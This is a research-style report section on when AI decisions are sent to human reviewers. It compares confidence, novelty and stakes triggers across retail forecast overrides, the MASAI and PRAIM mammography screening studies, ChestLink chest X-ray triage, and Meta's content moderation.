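Larger gains in profit did not always come with larger gains in accuracy. Merchants' changes to the forecasts raised profits more for products from large suppliers than for products from small ones, although the effects on forecast error were too similar to tell apart. A company that judged its merchants only by forecast value added would have missed the difference in profit.

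### Growth stage, newness and novelty

None of the three experiments computed a novelty score, so the question is how well their categories stand in for one.

| | Kesavan and Kushwaha | Revilla and colleagues | Kesavan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people could change | Removal of products from stores | Steps in the forecast | Forecasts used to set stock levels |
| What the experiment assigned | Stores, for each product | Products | Products |
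| Newer products | Growth stage | Launched within six months | Growth stage |
| Measure of success | Profit | Forecast error | Profit and forecast error |
| Effect of people on newer products | Better | Worse with full involvement | Better |

Growth stage is a weak proxy for novelty. A growing product already has some sales history, and the training data for an algorithm that covers thousands of parts includes many others that grew. The algorithm's typical mistake is also predictable, because past sales understate future demand when demand is rising. A merchant could beat it by keeping every growing product in stock, without recognising anything unusual about any of them.

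A recent launch is closer to novelty because the algorithm has little data on it. But a new flavour of toothpaste may sell much like the old ones, while a face mask that had been on sale for ten years faced unprecedented demand in early 2020. The six-month rule would flag the toothpaste but not the mask, which a novelty score that took recent conditions into account should flag.

Revilla and colleagues did not measure the AI's confidence, so their study does not test a confidence trigger, even though they call new products "high uncertainty". The AI's errors did not follow that label either. At 13 weeks, the AI working alone did worse on established products than on new ones, and established products were also where people improved the forecasts most.

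The results may conflict less than they seem to. People may help when they have evidence that the algorithm uses badly, such as a trend merchants notice in a product that has been growing for a year. They may do harm when neither has much evidence, as when forecasters judge a product launched last month. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. The experiments also differ in who chose the cases. Revilla and colleagues assigned people to products, as a review trigger would, while Kesavan and Kushwaha measured overrides that merchants chose to make.

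People could intervene in randomly chosen cases, but whether a product was new or growing was not random. Newer products may also differ from older ones in price, supplier or popularity, and any of these could explain part of the difference in results.

### Predicting which overrides will help

If overrides vary this much, a company may be able to screen them. *Maximizing Forecast Value Added through Machine Learning and "Nudges"* (Baker, 2021) sets a minimum forecast value added that makes an override worthwhile, and uses a model to predict whether a proposed override will reach it. Planners then get a nudge to reconsider the overrides that probably won't. In an earlier thesis, Baker had tested this approach on 703 overrides at a sporting goods retailer, and the predictions were right about 80% of the time. How impressive that is depends on how many overrides failed, because if 70% of them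 did, a model that rejected every override would be right 70% of the time.

An override was more likely to help if the algorithm had been doing badly on that product, if the planner lowered the forecast, or if the change was large compared with the usual random variation in sales. A 20-unit change is large if sales normally vary by 5 units but small if they vary by 40.

Only the algorithm's past accuracy is known before a planner starts work, so only that could trigger a review. This measure is closer to confidence than to novelty, and it doesn't exist for a new product. Checking the size and direction of the planner's change to the forecast can stop a bad override, but only after the planner has spent time on it.

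Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, tested such screening on prices. An algorithm sets a discount for each product, and managers can replace it with a larger one. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, ranked these overrides by the predicted difference in profit margin between the algorithm's price and the manager's. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando.

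The first experiment at Zalando covered 32,000 products and included only overrides with poor predictions. Blocking a random selection of these overrides increased profits. In the second experiment, which covered 650,000 products, blocking all overrides reduced revenue and had no clear effect on profits, but the overrides with good predictions did raise profits. Zalando could therefore gain from its managers' knowledge by accepting overrides with good predictions and blocking those with poor ones.

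One reason for the bad overrides was specific to the company, where managers had to set the same discount in every country while the algorithm could vary it. The screening method also relies on demand predictions, which are probably least reliable for unusual products. If the algorithm's prediction for a new fashion is wrong, the screen may block an override by a manager who has understood it.

### Correcting and combining forecasts

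A company can correct an override instead of blocking it. If a planner's increases have usually been twice as large as they should have been, the company can halve the next one. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found that a procedure for removing such biases improved adjusted forecasts.

Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023), in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, compared several ways of combining planners' judgement with algorithms in a laboratory experiment and a field study. Their method, Human-Guided Learning, trains a model that repeatedly adjusts the weights on human judgement and the model's predictions. It was more accurate than letting planners adjust forecasts, correcting their judgement statistically, combining separate forecasts or using judgement as one of the model's inputs. Another method that learns from human judgement did about as well.

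Weighting has a drawback when the planner knows a rare, decisive fact. Suppose the algorithm forecasts sales of 100 and the planner, who knows that the shop will be closed all week, forecasts zero. If past records give the planner a fixed weight of 40%, the combined forecast is 60. That weight may be right for the planner's usual guesses, but it is too low in this case. A company could avoid this by letting planners flag adjustments that are based on a specific event and checking those events separately.

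### Planners and newer AI systems

Planners also change their behaviour when a company changes its algorithm. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) combines two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was moving from a traditional forecasting model to an AI system. Planners reacted more strongly to errors from the AI, but made smaller adjustments as the system improved. Records from an older algorithm may therefore be a poor guide to how planners will adjust its replacement's forecasts. The researchers advise planners to adjust a forecast only when they know about a special event that the system doesn't account for, such as a strike at a supplier.

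In an experiment in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people improved on a language model's recommendations about how much stock to order. They changed the recommendations most after sudden jumps in demand. In one scenario, some orders never arrived. People often ordered more to make up for them, while the model sometimes failed to detect the loss and followed a standard formula. Both had evidence of the missing orders, so people can sometimes help by noticing an anomaly as well as by having extra information.

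This advantage may not last. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that revises forecasts as planners do, within set limits and with evidence for each change. If an agent can find the local festival or the competitor's sale by itself, planners will have fewer facts that the system lacks.

### The selection problem

Planners usually choose which forecasts to adjust, so records of their overrides are a poor guide to what would happen if a trigger chose the cases, even with the same planners and knowledge.

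Suppose a company has 1,000 forecasts, and planners know something important about 40 of them, such as a road closure near a shop. They adjust these 40 and also 60 others on a hunch. The informed changes reduce the error by 20 percentage points each, and the hunches increase it by 5. The average forecast value added across the 100 adjustments is:

(40 × 20 − 60 × 5) / 100 = 5 points

The company concludes that its planners are good at this and installs a novelty trigger, which sends them 100 forecasts. If the trigger has no connection with what planners know, only about four of the 100 will be forecasts they have facts about. If they feel obliged to change all 100, the average becomes:

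(4 × 20 − 96 × 5) / 100 = −4 points

If the planners leave the other 96 alone, the average is +0.8 points. They help less than before because 36 of the 40 forecasts they could have improved never reach them.

Planners' choice of which forecasts to adjust can also make them look worse than they are. If they mostly adjust forecasts for expensive products, or for products with a bad forecast last week, they may neglect others on which they would do better, and a trigger could direct them to those. The records cannot show how often this happens, because they contain no human forecast for products the planner left alone. They also seldom show whether the planner checked and accepted an unchanged forecast or never looked at it.

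Experiments solve only part of this problem. Because stores were chosen at random, the 2020 car parts experiment gives a fair measure of the overrides merchants wanted to make, but it doesn't show how they would have handled other products. Revilla and colleagues assigned the products, which is closer to a review queue, and their results for new launches are a reason not to send every new product to people for a full review. But their forecasters worked through the process step by step, which is different from glancing at a flagged forecast and deciding whether to change it.

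No field study has yet compared confidence, novelty and stakes as triggers on the same forecasts. A retailer could do this cheaply. Each week it could flag some forecasts by each trigger and some at random, then randomly choose which of the flagged forecasts go to planners. Planners could leave a forecast unchanged, and the company would record that they had reviewed it. The company would also need to let planners raise other cases themselves, because they may know something that all three triggers miss. For example, a planner may hear that the road outside a shop will close, while a product sold there has ordinary sales, a confident forecast and a modest margin.

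## Trials and deployed systems in medical screening

In most European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, although fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer. Radiologists are scarce, so some programmes have begun using AI to help decide whether an exam gets two readers, one or none. The systems with published results on patients route exams using the AI's estimate of disease risk and fixed rules about patients and images.

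### Routing in the MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading supported by an AI system called Transpara. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe what happened to an exam in the AI-supported group:

1. Transpara gave the exam a risk score from 1 to 10, on a scale meant to put about a tenth of exams at each level.
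2. Exams scoring below 10 went to one radiologist. Those scoring 10 went to two, and the second could see the first one's assessment.
3. Radiologists saw the risk score from the start, but first read the images without further help.
4. If the score was 8 or higher, they then turned on marks that highlighted suspicious areas.
5. They cleared the woman, recalled her for further tests or referred a difficult exam to a consensus meeting of two radiologists.

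The worklist also flagged roughly the 1% of exams with the highest risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall the women flagged unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but recalled only 39%.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports how well the score sorted the exams in an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women. The table covers the half who had AI-supported reading.

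| Risk score | Readers | Exams | Cancers found | Exams per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

This is a risk trigger, like the toxicity trigger for online comments, but it behaves much more like a confidence trigger because very few exams are almost certain to show cancer. Radiologists found cancer in 7% of the exams that scored 10 and in 28% of the flagged exams. If nearly every exam has less than a 50% chance of cancer, the riskiest exams are also the most uncertain, so a risk trigger and a confidence trigger would select nearly the same exams.

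In the interim analysis, AI support also reduced the number of readings by 44.3%, and the reduction was nearly the same in the full trial. Including consensus meetings, radiologists did about 1.15 readings per woman instead of 2.07.

### Results of MASAI

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the full results in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. They had waited two years to count interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. The table combines their results with the earlier counts from Hernström and colleagues.

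| | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. The data fit anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial met its main aim, which was to rule out an increase of 20% or more.

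Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (about 82 with AI and 93 without). Some of the other additional cancers may be slow-growing ones that the next screening round would have caught, or that would never have caused harm, but finding them still raises sensitivity. Of the 76 additional cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning that they had not spread into surrounding tissue.

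The trigger itself is also unlikely to account for the additional cancers found, because every exam in the comparison group already had two readers and routing could only take readers away. The gain probably came from another part of the package, such as the marks, the visible scores, the instruction to recall flagged women, or a change in how carefully radiologists read. Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the scores partly to exploit the prevalence effect, hoping for fewer misses among high-risk exams and fewer false alarms among low-risk ones.

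A Korean study called AI-STREAM suggests that the AI's marks help radiologists detect more cancers. It gave radiologists AI support in a programme where only one person reads each exam, so there was no second reader to assign. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a systematic review, reports that the radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.01 without it, a rise of 14%.

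The trigger did remove nearly half the readings without an apparent loss. The remaining reader still mattered for more than reading the images, because women in the trial could report symptoms such as a lump, which Transpara did not receive as input. In the interim analysis, symptoms led to 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores below 10. A lump is a broken-leg cue, and a system that clears low-risk exams without any reader would need another way to pick it up.

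### PRAIM and the safety net

The German PRAIM study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. The 119 radiologists could choose whether to use an AI system made by Vara, but two radiologists still read every exam.

Vara's system has two thresholds, as in the earlier replay of mammograms by Leibig and colleagues. It tags the least suspicious exams, about 57%, as "normal" in the worklist. If a radiologist judges one of the most suspicious 1.5% of exams to be unsuspicious, a "safety net" shows a warning, marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to reconsider. For the remaining exams, the system shows neither the tag nor the warning.

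The trigger for the warning is therefore a disagreement between a confident AI and a person. PRAIM shows in part who was right in such cases, which is the information that Peng and colleagues' theorem calls for:

| Disagreement | Exams | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| AI rated the exam highly suspicious, radiologist first judged it unsuspicious | 2,233 | 204 |
| AI tagged the exam normal, radiologists sent it to a consensus conference | 8,032 | 20 |

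About one in 11 of the safety net's warnings led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in 400 of the exams that radiologists questioned despite a "normal" tag. Radiologists rejected about half of the warnings, and only follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other radiologist reading the same exam might have caught some.

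The "normal" tag also affected radiologists' reading time, which had a median of 16 seconds for tagged exams, 30 seconds for exams with no AI opinion and 99 seconds for those in the safety net. An organisation can thus direct reviewers' attention while keeping them all in the process, although faster reading may make their check on the AI's "normal" exams less effective.

With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, 17.6% more than the 5.7 they found without it. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

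These figures are adjusted because PRAIM did not assign exams at random. Radiologists could see the "normal" tag before they chose which software to use. Some read the tagged exams in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious images. This left the comparison group with a larger share of suspicious exams, which would make AI-supported reading seem worse at finding cancer than it is.

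The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to exams that had a similar chance of ending up in either group, given the AI's tag and the radiologists involved. Before the correction, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, an increase of about 8%, so more than half of the reported benefit depends on the correction. The correction passed several checks, including one with a made-up intervention that should have had no effect and showed almost none. But it still assumes that nothing else important influenced which software a radiologist chose. MASAI doesn't need this assumption because it used random assignment.

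### Leaving some exams unread

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated the results if nobody had read the exams tagged "normal". Screening would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found in those exams, but the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and 15% fewer women would have been recalled.

A Spanish trial with 31,301 women tested a similar idea. Each exam went through two procedures in parallel, according to the abstract published by France's Institut national du cancer. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, exams that the AI rated low-risk were classed as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The second procedure reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that it found 15% more cancers but also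 recalled nearly 15% more women.

In routine use, ChestLink reports some chest X-rays without a radiologist. It signs off X-rays in which it finds nothing abnormal and sends all others to radiologists, according to Sectra's product page, *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*. Sectra, a Swedish firm, now owns ChestLink's developer, the Lithuanian company Oxipit. AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit* reports that ChestLink has European certification for autonomous use.

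This arrangement would catch the pneumothorax mislabelled as pneumonia, because only X-rays that the AI labels normal skip review. An unfamiliar disease goes unreviewed only if the AI confidently labels the X-ray normal.

In *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings*, Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues (2022) measured how often ChestLink wrongly clears a patient. They ran it on 9,579 past X-rays from health centres in the Finnish city of Oulu, and it cleared 1,701 of them. The original radiologists had described something abnormal in 156 of these. Two radiologists reviewed those 156 and judged the findings in 147 to be unimportant, such as healed rib fractures. The other nine were misses: four slightly enlarged hearts, four faint areas of increased density in the lungs and one small build-up of fluid.

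The miss rate among cleared X-rays is therefore 0.5% by the second judgement and about 9% by the first. The lower figure is probably closer to what matters for patients, but it also excludes findings visible only from the side, which were counted as unimportant because the software could not yet analyse side views. The researchers had no CT scans or later diagnoses to check against, so neither figure includes diseases that both ChestLink and the original radiologist missed. One of the researchers worked for Oxipit.

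A larger British evaluation found fewer disagreements. According to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, ChestLink cleared 9,821 X-rays as normal. Clinicians had reported an abnormality in 426 of them, and the researchers considered 15 of those clinically significant.

These were tests on past X-rays, so no patient's care depended on them. RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays* describes a similar study in Denmark, after which the researchers suggested larger trials in which radiologists would still check the AI's reports. The Norwegian hospital trust Vestre Viken has taken this cautious approach. Oxipit says that ChestLink will write preliminary reports there for radiologists to review, and that it may later work autonomously.

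### Fixed rules for unusual cases

None of these systems has a published novelty trigger that scores each image. They deal with unusual cases mainly through rules that someone wrote in advance:

| Unusual case | Where | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Patient under 18 | ChestLink | No automatic normal report |
| Chest X-ray taken lying down or from front to back | ChestLink | No automatic normal report |
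| Exam without an AI score | MASAI | Two radiologists read it |
| Blurred or badly positioned mammogram | MASAI | Radiologist can ask for new images |
| Breast implants | MASAI | Extra views, which the AI also analyses |
| Incompatible mammography machine | Transpara in the US | Outside the approved use |

ChestLink's rules on age and position are simple novelty triggers. They determine which kinds of X-ray the system may act on alone. Such rules are easy to check, and they still apply when the AI is highly confident about a child's X-ray. However, they treat a 17-year-old patient as unfamiliar and an 18-year-old as familiar. They also don't flag a rare disease in an adult who stands in the correct position.

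The MASAI trial shows that an organisation doesn't have to exclude an unusual group. It had no exclusion criteria, and for women with implants, radiographers took additional images with the implant pushed aside. The developers had set up Transpara to analyse these images as well. The published results do not give separate figures for these women, so it is unclear whether the AI was as accurate for them.

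When an exam had no AI risk score, MASAI went back to using two radiologists. This happened for 368 exams, or 0.7% of the AI-supported group, mostly because the software failed. The rule is a sensible default, but a missing score is a poor substitute for a novelty score, because an AI can usually compute a risk score for a disease it has never seen.

Poor images are a weak point in the evidence on ChestLink. Keski-Filppula and colleagues excluded X-rays that were poor quality, rotated or missing part of the lungs, and X-rays of pregnant women. Yet the two conditions they list for an automatic normal report are that the patient is an adult and that the X-ray was taken from back to front with the patient standing. Their miss rate therefore doesn't show how ChestLink handles a rotated image that nobody has removed.

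Trials can also exclude unusual diseases from their results. MASAI left out five women whose recall led to a diagnosis of lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. Four of them were in the AI-supported group. The exclusion was reasonable for a trial measuring breast cancer detection, but an unexpected disease on a mammogram is the kind of case that a novelty trigger should catch. Only one of the 600 breast cancers found at screening was an angiosarcoma, a rare cancer that starts in blood vessels, so even a trial of this size provides almost no evidence about how routing affects patients with unusual diseases.

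Fixed rules can also miss a change that affects a whole hospital. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes how Google's mammography AI ran in the background at 12 British screening sites, without influencing care. The new exams differed enough from the earlier data that the researchers had to reset the threshold. This can happen even when no single exam looks unusual. If a new machine makes every image slightly brighter and every risk score slightly higher, a threshold meant to select 10% of exams might select 20%.

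Hospitals can look for such changes by comparing the distribution of scores with the expected one. In MASAI, 7.2% of exams scored 10, although the scale was meant to give about 10% of exams that score. Oxipit says it makes a similar check before a new hospital starts using ChestLink, by running the system on the hospital's past X-rays and reports, sometimes several years' worth, to estimate how many X-rays it could clear with high certainty.

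### What regulators ask for

Regulators can deal with unfamiliar cases by limiting what a system is approved for. The American regulator, the FDA (2024), cleared a newer version of Transpara only for women having screening exams on compatible machines, and only for use by doctors qualified to read those exams. Under the clearance, Transpara is a reading aid, and decisions about patients should not rest on its analysis alone. The clearance therefore does not cover reporting without a doctor, which Europe allows for ChestLink.

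The manufacturer also had to show that the new version was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It tested the software on 10,207 exams that were not used to develop it, drawn from seven EU countries and the United States and from machines of several makes. In further tests, it compared results by age, ethnicity, breast density and tumour type. Such tests can reveal that the software works badly for a known group of patients, but they cannot include a disease or machine that nobody has thought of.

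The FDA's summary lists three functions for Transpara: marking suspicious areas with a score, linking the same area in different views, and scoring the whole exam for its likelihood of cancer. None of these is a novelty score, and the published accounts of Vara's system and ChestLink do not describe one either. All three products are commercial, so they may contain checks their makers have not disclosed, and other approved devices may work differently. But no published evidence from these systems shows whether a computed novelty score helps patients.

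### Comparing triggers in a trial

MASAI and PRAIM both compared AI-supported reading with ordinary reading. MASAI shows that a screening programme can use one reader with AI support instead of two readers for most women without finding fewer cancers. It doesn't show that risk was the best way to choose exams for a second reading, because no group in the trial had the same number of second readings chosen by a different criterion. PRAIM has the same limitation and was also not randomised.

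Combining studies does not solve this. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled MASAI and AI-STREAM with another Swedish study, in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists on every exam. The review gives the combined result but advises against using it, because the three studies addressed different questions.

A direct comparison could start from MASAI's procedure and keep two radiologists for exams with a score of 10. The screening programme would also give second readings to some low-scoring exams, chosen by novelty, by low confidence or at random, and count the cancers that the first radiologist had missed.

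Such cancers are rare, which makes it hard to test whether a novelty trigger finds more of them than random selection does. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that a second reader finds 0.44 additional cancers per 1,000 women, and the figure for low-scoring exams would be lower. Even at 0.44, a programme that gave 10,000 randomly chosen exams a second reading would find only four or five more cancers. The difference would be obvious if a novelty trigger found ten times as many, but if it found twice as many, a difference of about nine cancers to four could easily be due to chance.

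## Operating records of content moderation: risk, reach and unfamiliar content

Missed cancers are so rare that comparing triggers for human review would be difficult even in a large screening trial. Social media companies have no such shortage of cases, because people publish hundreds of billions of posts and comments each quarter on Meta's Facebook and Instagram. But moderation has no equivalent of a biopsy to show which decisions were right.

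### From detection to appeal

A post on Facebook or Instagram can pass through four stages:

1. **Detection.** Software checks the post when it goes up, and other users can report it.
2. **Automatic action.** If the software is nearly certain that the post breaks the rules, it can remove it.
3. **Human review.** The software sends less certain cases to reviewers and ranks them by urgency.
4. **Appeal.** The person who wrote the post, or someone who reported it, can challenge the decision. A few disputes then go to an outside body.

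The second stage described in Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) is a confidence trigger. Meta has since added a threshold at the other end. According to TechRound, its language models now remove posts from the review queue when they classify them as harmless with high confidence. People review the posts that fall between the two thresholds, much as radiologists read the intermediate cases in the mammography replay. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* adds that the software matches posts to reviewers who know the language and the subject.

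### Ranking by severity, spread and probability

Reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported, many of which were harmless. Meta now ranks the queue by severity (how likely the post is to lead to harm), virality (how quickly people are sharing it) and the probability that it breaks the rules. It doesn't publish a formula. The simplest one would multiply the three, as in this invented example:

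| Post | Probability of violation | Harm per 1,000 views | Views still to come | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open threat against a hostel | 90% | 10 | 50,000 | 450 |
| Coded call to attack a mosque | 20% | 10 | 20,000 | 40 |
| Insult that may be a joke | 50% | 1 | 6,000 | 3 |

An uncertainty trigger would put these posts in the opposite order. It would start with the insult, at 50%, and end with the threat.

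The score equals the expected gain from review if each post stays up until someone looks at it and the reviewer is always right. If the software would automatically remove the threat at a probability of 90%, review helps only in the one case in ten where the removal is a mistake. The post's place in the queue should then depend on the harm of silencing a legitimate post, not the harm of the threat. A ranking like this therefore needs to account for what happens to a post that nobody reviews.

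A stakes trigger that multiplies by the AI's probability can also miss unfamiliar content, for the same reason as a confidence trigger. If the classifier has never seen the code in the second post, it might give a 1% chance of a violation instead of 20%. The score would then drop from 40 to 2, below the insult's score.

Meta says people tend to make better decisions than technology on some kinds of content, including "novel" content. This is the first part of the claim under examination, but Meta gives no figures to support it, and novelty is not one of its three ranking factors.

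### Fewer automatic removals, then fewer reviewers

In January 2025 Meta announced that its software would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations, and that it would rely more on users to report less severe violations before it acted. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that the change halved enforcement mistakes in the United States, while the amount of violating content people saw changed little in most categories.

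A platform can make fewer mistakes by removing fewer posts, without judging them any better. If 90% of removals are correct, cutting removals from 1,000 to 500 cuts mistakes from 100 to 50. The digital rights group SMEX made this objection, and removals did fall sharply. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook's spam removals dropped from 730 million to 366 million in one quarter. Those counts are not limited to the United States, so they can't show how much of the American improvement came from removing less.

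Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely less on outside companies for moderation and deploy more advanced AI over the next few years. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that had supplied moderators.

By June, language models had replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. For some kinds of content, Meta planned to have AI handle 90% of tasks by the end of the year. In Meta's internal tests, the models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations. Some employees complained that the rollout was too fast, that the models had blocked harmless posts and that the company lacked good measures of the models' performance. Meta disputes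 this.

Meta has also changed its view of which work suits people. It now uses AI in areas where "adversarial actors are constantly changing their tactics", such as drug sales and scams, which is in some tension with its earlier remark about novel content. One of its new systems caught 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which any review team had found. Another caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

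The scam result mainly measures detection, since people can't judge an attempt that never reaches them. Neither result measures how well the AI does in the first days of a new tactic. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to switch to AI only where it has consistently beaten the existing systems in tests, but a model could pass on average and still do worse than people on the newest material.

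People will keep the final say on appeals against disabled accounts and on reports to the police. These decisions are routed by stakes, using fixed categories, so high AI confidence does not exempt them from human review.

### What the published error rates measure

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) introduced a measure called enforcement precision, the share of removals that were correct. It was over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. Less than 1% of all content was removed, and mistaken removals came to less than one in 1,000 posts. These figures do not cover violations that stayed up.

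Meta's *Q3 2022 Integrity and Safety Reports* (2022) explains prevalence as the likelihood that someone sees violating content the company missed. At a prevalence of 0.05%, five of every 10,000 views are of such content. Because prevalence counts views, it reflects a post's reach but not its severity. A call for arson counts the same as a mildly insulting post with the same number of views.

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users a right to challenge moderation decisions, and their appeals provide a third kind of record. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them.

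| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, over 90% on Facebook | Removals that Meta judges correct | Violations left up |
| Prevalence | Views of violating content | Wrongful removals, severity |
| 30% of appeals reversed | Contested decisions that platforms changed | Decisions nobody contested |
| 52% of closed disputes overturned | Decisions that outside bodies rejected | Nearly all decisions |

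A platform can reverse 30% of the decisions that users appeal even if it got fewer than 30% of all its decisions wrong. Suppose it removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them by mistake, and users appeal 200 of the removals, including 60 of the mistaken ones. If the platform judges every appeal correctly, it reverses 60 of the 200, or 30%, although only 10% of its removals were wrong.

In this example, appeals are also a good trigger for review. The 200 appealed removals include 60 mistakes, whereas 200 removals chosen at random would include about 20. People who appeal know things the AI may not, such as what they meant by a joke, so an appeal can supply a broken-leg cue that no score computed from the post would reflect. But the other 40 mistakes go unreviewed because nobody appealed, and people differ in how readily they appeal.

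Article 20(6) of the Act requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on these complaints and forbids platforms from deciding them by automated means alone. A user in the EU can therefore bring a person into the process however confident the AI is. The value of that person's review may depend on whether they judge the post afresh or just approve the AI's recommendation. The Commission's total doesn't separate these two kinds of review or show whether software or people made the original mistakes.

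Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. In the first half of 2025, such bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, also handles complaints about harmful posts that a platform left up, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In its first months it overturned more than three quarters of the decisions it ruled on. Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* notes that this figure includes cases decided in the user's favour because the platform never sent the content. The figure therefore partly measures how often platforms failed to respond.

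Appeals can reveal a fault that affects many posts at once, if someone is watching for it. Meta keeps a bank of banned images and automatically removes copies of them. A human reviewer once wrongly added a cartoon to the bank. The Verge Today reports that 215 people appealed the removals and 98% won, but the cartoon stayed in the bank until the case was taken up by the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. Each successful appeal had corrected only one post. A better trigger would have sent the bank entry itself to a reviewer after the first few successful appeals.

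A software fault can have the same effect. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals in late 2025. A sudden rise in successful appeals could reveal such a bug even if the software had assigned high confidence to every removal.

### The riots of summer 2024

On 29 July 2024 a teenager killed three girls at a dance workshop in the English town of Southport. False rumours that the attacker was a Muslim asylum seeker spread online, and riots broke out across the country. In *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025), the Oversight Board examined three Facebook posts from the following days. Users had reported all three, but Meta's software classified each as harmless and did so again when the users appealed. No person looked at the posts until the Board selected the cases, about four months later.

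| Post | Software | Meta's human review | Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text calling for people to smash mosques and burn buildings where migrants live | Keep | Remove | Remove |
| Image of a giant man chasing Muslim men, with a time and place to gather | Keep | Keep | Remove |
| Image of Muslim men, one with a knife, chasing a toddler near Parliament | Keep | Keep | Remove |

By the Board's standard, people did better than the software on one of the three posts. This is weak evidence either way, because the Board chose the cases and Meta's staff already knew how the riots had unfolded.

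The post that people judged correctly was also the least unusual. A call to burn down occupied buildings explicitly breaks an old rule, so a severity trigger ought to have caught it. In the case of the giant man, the situation was new. The hashtag on the image, "EnoughIsEnough", could be an ordinary political slogan, but people had used it to organise the earlier riots. A novelty score computed from the post alone might have been low, as it would be for Meehl's professor.

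Human review didn't help with the two images. Meta argued that the first contained no threat or clear target, and that its rules protect political speech about protests. Meta took the second to refer to the man falsely accused of the stabbings. The Board replied that this image showed four men, a different city and a male toddler. The Board blamed Meta's guidance, which was written mainly for text and which staff applied as a checklist. Reviewers who must follow the same checklist as the software may add little on an unfamiliar case, even if they understand it.

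### Slang and under-served languages

New slang and coded symbols are harder to moderate because a post may look ordinary to anyone who doesn't know the code. Meta says its newer systems understand code words and emoji meanings that change quickly and vary by region. The Oversight Board's co-chairs disagreed within days. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues wrote that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and asked Meta to publish test results for different cultures and conflict zones. Neither side gave error rates for newly coined terms.

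Language coverage has widened from about 80 languages to those spoken by 98% of people online, but it is less clear whether accuracy has kept up. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* warns that poor understanding of a language or its context leads platforms both to remove too much content and to leave too much up.

Meta's precision figures would not show this, because each covers a whole platform worldwide. For example, if 95% of removals were in well-covered languages and 92% of those were correct, overall precision would be 90% even if only 52% of removals in the remaining languages were correct. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* (2026), from the digital rights network APC, argues that staff cuts will do the most harm where moderation was already weak.

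Reviewers who speak the language may do better, but the platform has to have hired some. If a post in an under-served language gets a high novelty score and goes to a reviewer who relies on machine translation, that reviewer may be less able to judge it than the AI.

### Sending a crisis to specialists

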